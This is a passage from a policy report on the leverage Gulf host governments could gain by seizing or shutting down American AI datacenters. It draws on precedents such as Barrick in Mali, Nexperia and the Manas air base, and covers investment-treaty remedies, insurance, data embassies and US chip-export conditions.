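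Barrick and Mali settled on 24 November 2025. Barrick agreed to pay 244 billion CFA francs (about $430 million), but only 144 billion (about $254 million at the same exchange rate) was new cash, due within six days of signing. Barrick had paid 50 billion the year before and would cover another 50 billion by giving up tax credits, according to Claims Journal's *Barrick to Pay Mali $430 Million to Settle Gold Mine Dispute* (2025). Barrick also dropped its arbitration case. In return, Mali would drop its charges, release four jailed employees and give back operational control, according to Reuters' *Barrick to pay $430m to settle Mali gold mine dispute* (2025). Barrick's lawyer said Mali would also return the seized gold.

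Mali gained cash but lost most of a year's production, along with the taxes and its own fifth of the profits. Barrick did better than it would seem from the payment alone. Its permit for the Loulo part of the complex was due to expire in early 2026, and USAfrica's *Barrick Mining settles long-running conflict with Mali government* (2025) cites people familiar with the deal who said it included a ten-year extension. Barrick's shares reached a record high on the news.

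Mali's case was entirely about money, and the government could immediately seize something valuable. Three tonnes of gold can fit in a helicopter and be sold anywhere. A host that seized a datacenter would earn nothing until it had working machines and customers willing to connect to them.

### Nexperia, divided between the Netherlands and China

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, for cars and household electronics. It is based in the Netherlands, but Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and its plants in Asia cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. About 70 percent of its shipments used to come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply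 Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch and Chinese governments therefore each had custody of half of the production line.

The Dutch government acted first. On 30 September 2025, its economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Europe's supply of chips (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech, of improperly moving money and technology to a foreign entity. Nexperia told its customers that, for a year, it could not relocate parts of the company or dismiss executives without permission (*Update on company developments*, 2025).

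A week later, in a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a temporary administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that nobody has expropriated the shares, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns them. That may be right in law, but Wingtech has lost most of what ownership normally provides. The case is an example of a host country changing who controls a company without taking legal ownership of it.

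China replied on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Carmakers in Europe and elsewhere began to run short of chips. China started to grant exemptions after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October. The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) reported in early November that some shipments had resumed. On 19 November the Netherlands suspended its order, 50 days after issuing it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called China's easing of the ban "a show of goodwill" and the suspension a constructive step in return.

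The export ban, the most recent apparent success of custody in a case involving chips, worked only in part. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) gave much of the credit for the resumed shipments to a trade deal between Washington and Beijing, so the Dutch concession resulted from a larger bargain. The Dutch minister could suspend only his own order, so the court's measures stayed in force and Wingtech did not get its company back.

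The two halves of Nexperia then began cutting off each other's supplies. Within weeks of the Dutch order, headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and cut off its access to company systems and data. John Chang, who runs Nexperia China, recalled having orders and customers but nothing to process. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an August 2026 report for the Chinese state site China.org.cn, quotes him as saying that the firm now made nearly all its chips from Chinese sources. A month later, his company told Yicai Global that the new wafers had only reached trial production in July and August, and that the three main product lines would become self-sufficient by the end of the year. Even on this more modest account, China replaced the lost supply in roughly a year.

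Headquarters has not recovered either. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million (Evertiq, *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units*, 2026), about 25 percent below its quarterly average in 2024. It also recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech is worse off. Its revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion yuan in the same months of 2025.

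The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Wingtech had sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia, and the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal. Rival chipmakers that picked up the lost orders may have benefited most so far.

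A Gulf datacenter would split in a similar way, leaving the host country with the machines but not the supply of new chips and models. China could rebuild its half of Nexperia because Chinese factories could already make wafers for simple transistors. The UAE has no such industry, and the only large alternative to American AI chips is Chinese chips, which are in short supply even in China.

### Kyrgyzstan and the air base at Manas

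The United States opened an air base at Manas airport, outside Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, in December 2001 and used it to move troops in and out of Afghanistan. Kyrgyzstan owned the site and originally charged about $2 million a year in rent. After a change of government in 2005, the new president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, asked for $200 million, and in 2006 the two sides settled on $17.4 million as part of a larger aid package.

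In February 2009 Bakiyev announced in Moscow that he would close the base. Russia had just promised Kyrgyzstan more than $2 billion in loans and aid. Parliament voted for the closure, and the government gave the Americans 180 days to leave. In June, with the deadline two months away, Kyrgyzstan and the United States signed a new agreement that raised the rent to $60 million a year and renamed the base the Transit Center. The United States also promised money for the airport and other projects.

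Bakiyev's threat was easy to believe because Kyrgyzstan only had to stop the Americans from operating their air base, not run it itself. Washington could withhold rent and aid, but Russia had offered far more than the old rent. The United States was also sending more troops to Afghanistan that year and had no equally good base nearby. The episode took less than five months, and the extra $42.6 million a year added up to roughly $213 million by the time the Americans left in June 2014.

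The Kyrgyz government took money from both sides, but not for long. Russia paid part of what it had promised, then held back most of the rest. Protesters overthrew Bakiyev in April 2010, and his successors let the lease run out. By then the base was worth less to Kyrgyzstan, because the war was winding down and the Americans could move their transit flights to Romania.

### How Gulf datacenters compare

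The last row of the table is inferred from what companies and governments have announced, since nobody has tested it.

| Case | Could the host run it alone? | What could the owner's side withhold? | Who gained? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, from 1973 | Not at first | Managers, technology, buyers | Saudi Arabia, while the Americans kept their access to oil | 7 years to full ownership |
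| Abu Dhabi oil, from 1973 | Not at first | The same | Both sides | A year to a majority; foreigners still there |
| Leased aircraft in Russia, from 2022 | Yes, with smuggled or stripped parts | Parts and maintenance, already cut off | Russia, at the insurers' expense | Weeks to take, over 3 years to compensate |
| Barrick in Mali, 2023–25 | Partly | Managers, investment, a legal claim | Mali in cash; Barrick kept the mine | About 2 years |
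| Nexperia, from 2025 | Neither host could at first | Wafers on one side, packaging on the other | Mostly rival firms | 50 days to suspend the Dutch order; ownership unresolved |
| Manas air base, 2009 | It did not need to | Rent and aid | Kyrgyzstan, for five years | Under 5 months |
| A Gulf AI datacenter | Partly, if local engineers have the passwords | New chips, new models, repairs | Unknown | Unknown |

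Of these cases, Manas is the closest to a shutdown threat, since an eviction is as easy to order and call off as a power cut. But Bakiyev had Russian financial backing, and his tenant, the United States, was in the middle of a war. For the UAE, that backing would have to come from China, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. OpenAI can also replace 200 megawatts far more easily than the Pentagon could replace a base near Afghanistan. If one site held a large share of OpenAI's training capacity, the company would be in much the same position as the Pentagon.

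An actual datacenter takeover would look more like Nexperia, because each side would be left with equipment that works badly without the other's. The Russian planes suggest that a host willing to improvise could still use the equipment it held for several years, which may be most of a chip's useful life.

Money mattered in all the cases except perhaps Nexperia, but it is the weakest motive in the Gulf. Barrick's $430 million was a large sum for Mali, as was $60 million a year for Kyrgyzstan, but neither would matter much to a Gulf sovereign wealth fund. A Gulf government that used a datacenter as leverage would more likely want newer chips, weapons or a change in American policy, as China wanted a change in Dutch policy in the Nexperia dispute. Only Washington could grant those demands, whereas a company could agree to pay higher rent by itself.

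## What does investment law offer a developer whose datacenter is seized?

International law lets a government take foreign property if it pays compensation. An owner who challenges a seizure is therefore mostly arguing about money, and the dispute often lasts longer than the useful life of an AI chip. The United States also has no investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which makes a challenge harder for American companies there.

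### The rule and the dispute over compensation

Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding, lets a government expropriate a foreigner's property if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, and pays compensation. A host that seized a datacenter could easily name a public purpose, such as national security, but it would have more trouble denying discrimination if it took only the American-owned data halls. Governments have argued longest over how much compensation they owe.

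In 1922 Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, in breach of a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1928 that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Poland had to restore the owners to the position they would have been in without the seizure, or pay the equivalent. Because this seizure was illegal, lawyers have argued ever since about whether a government should pay less for a legal one.

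In 1938 Mexico was taking American-owned farmland and oil companies. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, meaning full value, paid soon, in money the owner could use abroad. Mexico replied that no such rule applied to a general land reform. The United States still writes Hull's formula into its investment treaties. In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, which calls for "appropriate" compensation, a term vague enough for rich and poor countries to interpret differently. The resolution also says that states should honour in good faith the investment agreements they freely make.

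Most modern investment treaties require a state that seizes foreign property to pay its market value. The old dispute over how much a state owes now matters mainly to investors not covered by a treaty, including American companies in the two Gulf countries.

### Contracts that promise not to seize

A developer could ask the host government for a stabilisation clause, a promise not to change or cancel the contract by passing a new law. *Stabilization Clauses in Int'l Petroleum Transactions* (2002) explains that oil companies are exposed to political risk for a long time because they spend heavily at the start and recover the money slowly. Two oil arbitrations show how much protection such a clause may give.

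The first concerned 14 concessions that Libya had granted to Texaco and another American company between 1955 and 1968, then nationalised in 1973 and 1974. Libya refused to take part, so the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, heard only the companies. He held in 1977 that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a contract, so it can't cite sovereignty to escape that contract. ICCA's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* records that he found the nationalisation in breach of the concessions and ordered Libya to perform them. Libya did not return the oilfields, but within months it settled by supplying $152 million worth of crude oil.

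Kuwait nationalised the concession of Aminoil, an American oil company, in 1977. In the 60-year concession agreement, Kuwait had promised not to annul the agreement by legislation or any other act. In the award, reproduced in TransLex's *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), most of the tribunal thought this promise did not bar nationalisation. Giving up the right to nationalise was so serious, they reasoned, that a state would have to do it expressly, and probably only for a limited period. Kuwait therefore had not broken its contract, though it still owed compensation.

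A datacenter contract could pass the *Aminoil* test more easily than an oil concession because it could explicitly name expropriation and run for ten years, longer than the chips will be worth having. Arbitrators are not bound by earlier awards, but they do read them. *International Arbitration of Petroleum Disputes* (Bishop, 1998) treats the published oil awards as material from which lawyers can derive customary law.

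Dupuy's remedy would suit a datacenter less well than an oilfield, which would still have oil in it if returned after four years. If the chips lost 40 percent of their value each year, as in the earlier example, an owner who got them back after four years would have machines worth 13 percent of their value when the host took them.

### Which treaties cover American companies in the Gulf

An investment treaty lets a company bring its own claim against the host country. Without such a treaty or a contract that provides for arbitration, the company generally has to try the host's courts and then ask its home government to take up the case. That government may trade the claim away or do nothing. American owners of property that Cuba took in the early 1960s hold officially certified claims worth $1.9 billion, and by 2025 Cuba had paid none of it.

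UNCTAD's *United States of America*, the UN trade agency's list of American treaties, shows no investment treaty with Saudi Arabia or the UAE. It does list a 2003 framework agreement on trade and investment with Saudi Arabia and a similar one with the UAE, signed in 2004 but not in force. Such agreements set up consultations between governments and do not let companies sue. Bahrain has had an investment treaty with the United States since 2001, and Oman has a trade agreement with an investment chapter. If a host seized a datacenter directly owned by Amazon, the company would have better legal protection in Bahrain than in the UAE, where much more American compute is planned.

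All three governments belong to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Membership alone isn't enough to bring a claim, because both sides must also consent in writing. A state usually consents through a treaty, but it can also consent in a contract with a single company, as ICSID's *Contract-Based ICSID Arbitration* (2026) discusses. A contract is the obvious route for an American developer with enough bargaining power to get a consent clause. The best time to ask for one is before construction, while the developer can still decide to build in Texas instead.

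The developer would need to check who signs the arbitration clause. ICSID's *Contracting States and Measures Taken by Them* (2026) lists the regional governments and state agencies that members have approved as parties to ICSID cases. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has listed any, although a state can approve one for a particular contract. A clause signed by G42, or even by the emirate of Abu Dhabi, might therefore fail to give the developer access to ICSID arbitration unless the federal government had also approved it.

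In 1980 Saudi Arabia notified ICSID that it might withhold "all questions pertaining to oil and pertaining to acts of sovereignty". A decree seizing a datacenter looks very much like an act of sovereignty. Lawyers generally read such notifications as warnings about what a state will agree to, so the Saudi one would not cancel a clear consent given later. A company should still get the Saudi government to say in the contract that the notification does not apply. The UAE has made no such notification.

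Saudi Arabia also has a domestic investment law, issued in August 2024, that allows the state to expropriate only after a final court ruling, in the public interest and for fair compensation. Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker, rates the risk of expropriation there as low and cites this law. The law would help a developer against an overzealous ministry, but less against the king's own government, which can amend it by decree.

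### Investing through a third country

An American company can gain treaty protection by owning its Gulf property through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host state. Critics call this treaty shopping. *Dutch Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2023), by the Transnational Institute, a campaign group that wants such treaties ended, describes the Netherlands as a gateway for the practice, with 75 treaties in force. But a Dutch subsidiary would not provide this protection in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The Netherlands signed a treaty with the UAE in 2013, but it has never entered into force, as the Dutch government's *Agreement on Encouragement and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* (2013) confirms. The Netherlands has no investment treaty with Saudi Arabia.

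Other routes are open. The dates below, when each treaty entered into force, come from UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* and UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia*.

| Where the investor is based | Treaty with the UAE | Treaty with Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None |
| United Kingdom | 1993 | None |
| Netherlands | Signed 2013, not in force | None |
| France | 1995 | 2004 |
| Germany | 1999 | 1999 |
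| Switzerland | 1999 | 2008 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 2007 | 2004 |
| Singapore | 2012 | 2007 |
| Japan | 2020 | 2017 |

Many investors seem to hold their UAE investments through companies in countries that have investment treaties with the UAE. OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* estimates that treaties cover about 80 percent of the foreign investment in the UAE, most of it under the treaties with Switzerland, with Belgium and Luxembourg, and with Mauritius. The economically important treaties tend to be the older ones, whose broad wording gives arbitrators more discretion. The OECD wants the UAE to update them, though an investor with a holding company in Luxembourg would probably prefer to keep the older wording.

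The subsidiary has to be more than a shell company, at least under some treaties. *MAKAE Europe SARL v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by Gaffney and Fredah, describes how a French fashion and restaurant company lost a $570 million claim because it could not show enough control over its Saudi shops. The case began in 2017 and ended in 2021 without a ruling on whether Saudi Arabia had done anything wrong. It also matters when the company sets up the subsidiary. When the tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary to challenge a packaging law it already expected, a tribunal threw out the claim as an abuse. A company worried that Abu Dhabi might seize its datacenter in 2030 would have to set up its structure while relations are good.

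### A claim from notice to payment

Suppose that Ostria, the invented host country, has the same treaties as the UAE and seizes the 500-megawatt site where a San Francisco developer rents compute. No treaty in force covers the Dutch pension fund that owns the building or the Seattle cloud company. The New York leasing company is better placed to bring a treaty claim because it bought the chips through a Luxembourg subsidiary that has its own staff and signed the purchase itself.

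The developer is the party that needs the compute, but it may have no claim against Ostria. Investment law protects owners, and the largest AI developers mostly rent their compute. This developer rented the machines from the Seattle company and would struggle to show that it had an investment in Ostria. Its model is on the servers, but it still has other copies, so it has lost the model's secrecy, which is hard to price.

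The Luxembourg subsidiary starts with a formal notice. The UAE's model treaty then requires the two sides to try to settle for three months, and its treaty with Indonesia requires six. After that, the two sides choose arbitrators, usually three. Ostria will probably argue first that the tribunal has no power to hear the case. Treaty cases commonly take four to five years from filing to award. In the meantime, the tribunal can tell Ostria not to make the dispute worse, but it can't force Ostria to comply.

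If Ostria has only switched the site off, the subsidiary must also show that this amounts to expropriation. Tribunals ask how much of the investment's value the measure destroyed and for how long. Egypt lost a case over two hotels that its state company had seized for about a year. But when Canada banned hazardous waste exports for more than a year, the tribunal ruled that this was not expropriation, though it found that Canada had broken other promises in the treaty. A three-month shutdown would probably not count as expropriation either. The subsidiary could still claim unfair treatment and might win damages for three months of lost rent. The law is therefore weakest against denial, the easiest threat for a host to carry out.

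Compensation would depend on how the tribunal values the site. At Stargate UAE's price, and assuming computing equipment is 80 percent of the cost, the chips in a 500-megawatt site would have cost about $12 billion. If Ostria seizes them after a year, their book value would be $9.6 billion if they are written off evenly over five years. Their resale value would be $7.2 billion if prices fall by 40 percent a year. The owner would prefer a valuation based on income. At the rental prices in the Carnegie model, the site's revenue would be about $12 billion in the next year and, if it fell by 40 percent annually, about $26 billion over four years. A tribunal would subtract running costs and discount the later years, but the result could still be far above the resale value.

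Treaties usually base compensation on the asset's value just before the seizure, which helps a datacenter owner whose hardware loses value quickly. If a chip shortage made the machines worth more afterwards, the owner would argue that the seizure was illegal and cite *Chorzów Factory* to claim the later value.

The *Aminoil* award shows how much deductions and interest can change what an investor receives. The tribunal valued the company's assets at about $206 million and subtracted $123 million that Aminoil owed Kuwait. It then added 17.5 percent a year for interest and inflation, which raised the remaining $83 million to nearly $180 million. Kuwait paid this about five years after the nationalisation. According to TransLex's commentary, the tribunal was guided by the "reasonable rate of return" that both sides had expected, not by everything the company might have earned.

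States win treaty cases somewhat more often than investors, and investors who win get on average about 40 percent of what they claimed. A losing state can also ask an ICSID committee to annul the award, which adds a year or two. ConocoPhillips, the American oil company, lost its projects in Venezuela in 2007 and sued through Dutch subsidiaries. It won more than $8 billion in 2019, but an annulment committee did not reject Venezuela's challenge until January 2025. By then the company had collected a small part of what it was owed.

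### Collecting the money

Every ICSID member must treat an award as a final judgment of its own courts, so the Luxembourg subsidiary could look for Ostrian property in more than 150 countries. But courts won't let it seize embassies or warships, will almost never let it seize central-bank reserves, and generally treat state-owned companies as separate from the state. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company with an award against Venezuela, needed years of litigation in American courts to show that the government controlled the state oil company so closely that the oil company's shares in an American refiner could be used to pay the debt.

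An award against the UAE would be easier to collect than one against Venezuela. The UAE's sovereign funds have well over a trillion dollars, much of it invested in countries where courts enforce awards, and the UAE needs those countries' goodwill to keep investing there. Pillsbury's *Abu Dhabi Oil & Gas Update*, a law firm's guide, says that American courts favour enforcement unless the arbitration had gross procedural errors or a biased arbitrator. The UAE also has experience with treaty cases, having faced at least seven by April 2025, according to the OECD. An Emirati government that lost a case would probably pay eventually, though perhaps after bargaining the amount down.

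Claimants have recovered most reliably when their own government already held the host's money. After Iranian revolutionaries took the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. A 1981 settlement put part of that money into an account to pay awards from a new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, and American claimants eventually received more than $2.5 billion. Some could also rely on a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which, as quoted in a separate opinion published by the tribunal, required "adequate provision" for compensation "at or prior to the time of taking".

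### Political-risk insurance

An owner who doesn't want to wait for a tribunal can insure against expropriation. Private insurers and some governments sell such policies, which typically cover outright seizure and a series of measures that together have the same effect. Cover for war damage is usually separate, and a buyer in the Gulf would want both after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's datacenters.

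Insurance policies may not cover some of the ways a host might apply pressure. They generally exclude losses from ordinary regulation that applies to everyone, so a power-rationing order that named no company might not be covered. They also exclude losses that the owner provoked, for example by breaking the contract. They often have a waiting period of six months or more before a seizure becomes an insured loss. Under such a policy, a host that closed a site for four months and then got its concession would have caused no insured loss. The owner also normally bears a share of the risk, often 10 percent.

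Another limit is that the private insurance market will usually cover at most a few billion dollars on one project, while the chips in the Ostrian example cost about $12 billion.

Insurers may also dispute the claim. AerCap claimed about $2 billion for the aircraft it lost in Russia but won only about half, because the London court ruled that the loss fell under the war-risks part of the policy, which had a lower limit. A leasing company can survive recovering half the money after three years, but that would do little for a developer that needed the machines in the first month.

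Insurance might make a seizure slightly easier. The insurer bears the owner's loss, the host pays nothing at the time, and an owner who expects a payout has less reason to fight. But when the insurer is a government agency, it takes over the owner's claim after paying, and the host then owes money to another state.

### Whether a later award would deter a seizure

In the earlier example, a host that expected only three more payments gained a net $7.6 billion by seizing machines worth $13 billion to it. To deter the seizure, an award would have to cost the host at least $7.6 billion in today's money.

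Suppose a tribunal awards the full $13 billion with 5 percent annual interest, and the host pays six years after the seizure. The payment would be about $17.5 billion, which at the example's discount factor of 0.9 equals a cost of $9.3 billion at the time of the seizure. That would deter the host only if it thought the chance of paying was at least 82 percent. If the tribunal awarded only 40 percent of the machines' value, the equivalent cost would be $3.7 billion, and the host would seize them even if it was certain to pay.

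An award would deter a more impatient host even less. At a discount factor of 0.8, the machines are worth $11.5 billion to the host and the three payments $4.9 billion, while the full award costs it $4.6 billion. Seizing the site and later paying the award in full would leave the host about $7 billion ahead, compared with $4.9 billion from cooperating.

Higher interest would close much of this gap. At the 17.5 percent used in *Aminoil*, the same award would cost the more patient host about $18 billion today, more than it gained. But more than half of that rate compensated for the inflation of the late 1970s, and tribunals now tend to choose rates closer to ordinary commercial ones.

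If a Gulf government wanted compute that the United States had stopped selling, it might see an arbitration award as the price of the machines rather than as a punishment. Three arbitrators would set that price later, and the government has the money to pay it. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that defenders of investor arbitration argue that awards are limited to money or restitution and can't force a government to change its laws. That limit reassures voters who worry about health rules, but it also means that a tribunal can't make a host reconnect a datacenter while the developer still needs it.

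The award would put some indirect pressure on the host. The OECD warns the UAE about reputational damage as well as the cost of compensation, and a ruling by neutral arbitrators would make it easier for other governments to join in sanctions. But both effects would come late, and they matter most to a host that still hopes to attract new investment. Such a host already has good reasons not to seize a datacenter.

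### Data embassies

A data embassy, by contrast, is meant to keep the host's officials from entering in the first place. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks and wanted copies of its state records outside its borders, set up the first one in Luxembourg. The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, signed in June 2017, makes the Estonian server rooms "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and Luxembourg may not restrict its communications. Monaco signed a similar agreement in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

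Two clauses would need rewriting for an AI site. The agreement presumes Estonia's consent to entry in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures, and a host could claim an emergency quite often at a campus with gas turbines, diesel tanks and liquid cooling. The agreement also protects only a state's own data and equipment. OpenAI is a company, so Washington would have to negotiate immunity on its behalf and would presumably be responsible for what happened inside.

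Saudi Arabia has proposed to do this by statute, in a draft Global AI Hub Law that its communications regulator published in April 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the draft provides for three types of hub and for data embassies, which would host a foreign entity's data and systems under the laws of a foreign country. A guest country would be the sole operator of a "Private Hub", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an "Extended Hub", Saudi courts would have some role in assisting foreign ones. Introl, in its company blog post *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, expected the final text in early 2026. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* still described the draft as under review, so developers can't yet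 rely on it.

The draft had a commercial purpose from the start. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected embassy status to help the kingdom obtain then-restricted American chips, because the machines would be under foreign law while on Saudi soil. CSIS describes similar Emirati proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign firms as well as governments keep their data and systems under their own national laws.

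Immunity would be most useful against the milder measures, such as searches and data orders. The host's own agreement would forbid both, so it could no longer present them as routine law enforcement. If officials entered anyway, the host would be breaking a promise to the American government, which would find that harder to ignore than a contract dispute between a cloud company and G42.

A determined host can still break its promise. Iran's new rulers held American diplomats for 444 days even though one of the most widely accepted treaties made the Tehran embassy inviolable. The International Court of Justice ordered their release within six weeks of the embassy's seizure, but Iran ignored the order. The hostages came home after a negotiation in which frozen Iranian assets mattered much more than the court's order.

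The host could also cut the electricity without entering the building. The Estonian agreement obliges Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition", so this would probably breach it. Estonia's remedy would be to ask for a tribunal of three arbitrators. If the two governments couldn't agree on them within three months, either could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing ones, and the hearing would begin only after that. Luxembourg could also end the arrangement lawfully with 24 months' notice. A developer could move its work elsewhere in that time, so a notice clause like this is quite valuable, but only if the host keeps the power on until the notice period ends.

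## What conditions have the United States and its companies attached to AI chips in the Gulf?

Gulf buyers of advanced AI chips have generally needed a US export licence, which is government permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer abroad. Washington can therefore set terms before the host has custody of the chips, while it can still block the shipment. In January 2025 officials tried limits on where chips could be located. They then tried a bargain over investment and security, and since July 2026 they have used a list of approved buyers in the UAE who need no licence. Officials wrote most of these terms to keep chips away from China, and only some of the terms would help much if a host threatened to shut down a site.

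### The location limits of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It let large, trusted companies earn standing permission to build abroad instead of applying for a licence each time. An American company with this permission had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI compute in the United States. It could put at most 25 percent outside the United States and 18 close allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group, such as the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

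A company with 10 gigawatts of compute could therefore have put up to 700 megawatts in the UAE and another 700 in Saudi Arabia. If both governments had shut down those datacenters on the same day, the company would have lost 14 percent of its compute. A government can demand more when a shutdown would cause the developer a larger loss, so a ceiling on the share in one country also limits what that country can demand. OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2026 is 5.7 gigawatts. Seven percent of that would be about 400 megawatts, which the company would add elsewhere in five to six weeks at its average pace of growth.

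However, the cap applied only to the company that held the permission, and OpenAI rents nearly all its compute. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon could each have put 7 percent of their own machines in Abu Dhabi and rented them all to OpenAI, which might then have depended on the UAE for much more than 7 percent of its compute.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a trusted company from a country like the UAE could apply separately to buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, about a third more than the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold. Those chips would have been in addition to the American companies' share, but a host gains little leverage over foreigners by threatening its own company's machines.

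The same fact sheet listed "keeping frontier training at home" among the rule's aims, so the rule was concerned with where the machines were as well as who used them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* praised the rule's design but questioned the burden it placed on allies and partners. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate the next administration, which proved true of China but not of the caps.

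Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Two days later, Trump unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

The cap might still have allowed that campus. If American companies used 4 of the 5 gigawatts, they would need about 57 gigawatts worldwide to stay within 7 percent, which is conceivable by 2030. But the cap would have stopped them from building in Abu Dhabi faster than they built elsewhere. The measures that followed have no comparable limit on the share of a company's compute in one country.

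### What the UAE promised in May 2025

The two governments' published terms are short. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provides for a first 1-gigawatt datacenter that meets "robust US security standards", easier Emirati investment in the United States, and a working group within 30 days to monitor progress, but it sets no penalties.

The White House's account of Trump's visit also included a more demanding promise that the UAE would build or finance American datacenters at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first chip licences under the framework followed Emirati plans to match the licences' value dollar for dollar.

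This promise resembles the exchange of hostages that Williamson described. The hostage is the Emirati investment in American datacenters, which grows with the site it protects. In the earlier shutdown example, a month's closure cost the developer $1.0 billion and the host $0.2 billion, and the threat was worth $0.4 billion a month to the host. If Washington responded by freezing $0.5 billion a month of Emirati income from American datacenters, the host's loss would rise to $0.7 billion and the value of its threat would fall to $0.15 billion. If Washington froze $0.8 billion, the threat would be worth nothing. Washington could freeze the owner's profits while leaving the machines on for their American tenants. A host would find this harder to imitate because it usually wants the developer to feel the loss.

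After the last chip delivery to Abu Dhabi, the US government could still threaten to freeze an Emirati datacenter in Texas, as it froze Iran's assets in 1979.

The weak points are size and credibility. G42's cloud business was running 80 megawatts of sites in Texas and New York, compared with 200 megawatts of finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. This comparison omits the minority stake that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds in the American Stargate project as a founding investor. The published terms don't specify how to count such a stake, or what would happen if the UAE fell behind. An administration courting Emirati money may also be reluctant to freeze any of it.

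The other main assurance came from Howard Lutnick, who said American companies would operate the campus's datacenters. If those companies alone held the passwords, a host country that took over the buildings would have trouble using the machines, though it could still cut the power.

Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, described the security terms as a "Regulated Technology Environment" for Emirati buyers, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. He presented these measures as protection against diversion and unauthorised access, in a statement quoted by Combs in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*. The statement doesn't cover cases where the Emirati government, one of the two overseers, itself orders interference.

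### The licences of late 2025

The first large licences specified how many chips could be shipped. Microsoft received permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to the UAE. It had already brought in the equivalent of 21,500 under the Biden administration.

On 19 November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Microsoft's licence was smaller, even though its figure was 60,400, because that figure is in A100s, a much older chip. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, 60,400 A100s are equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 8,000 GB300s, depending on the type of calculation.

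At Humain's figure of 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the 35,000 chips licensed to G42 would need about 108 megawatts and would have filled just over half of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them.

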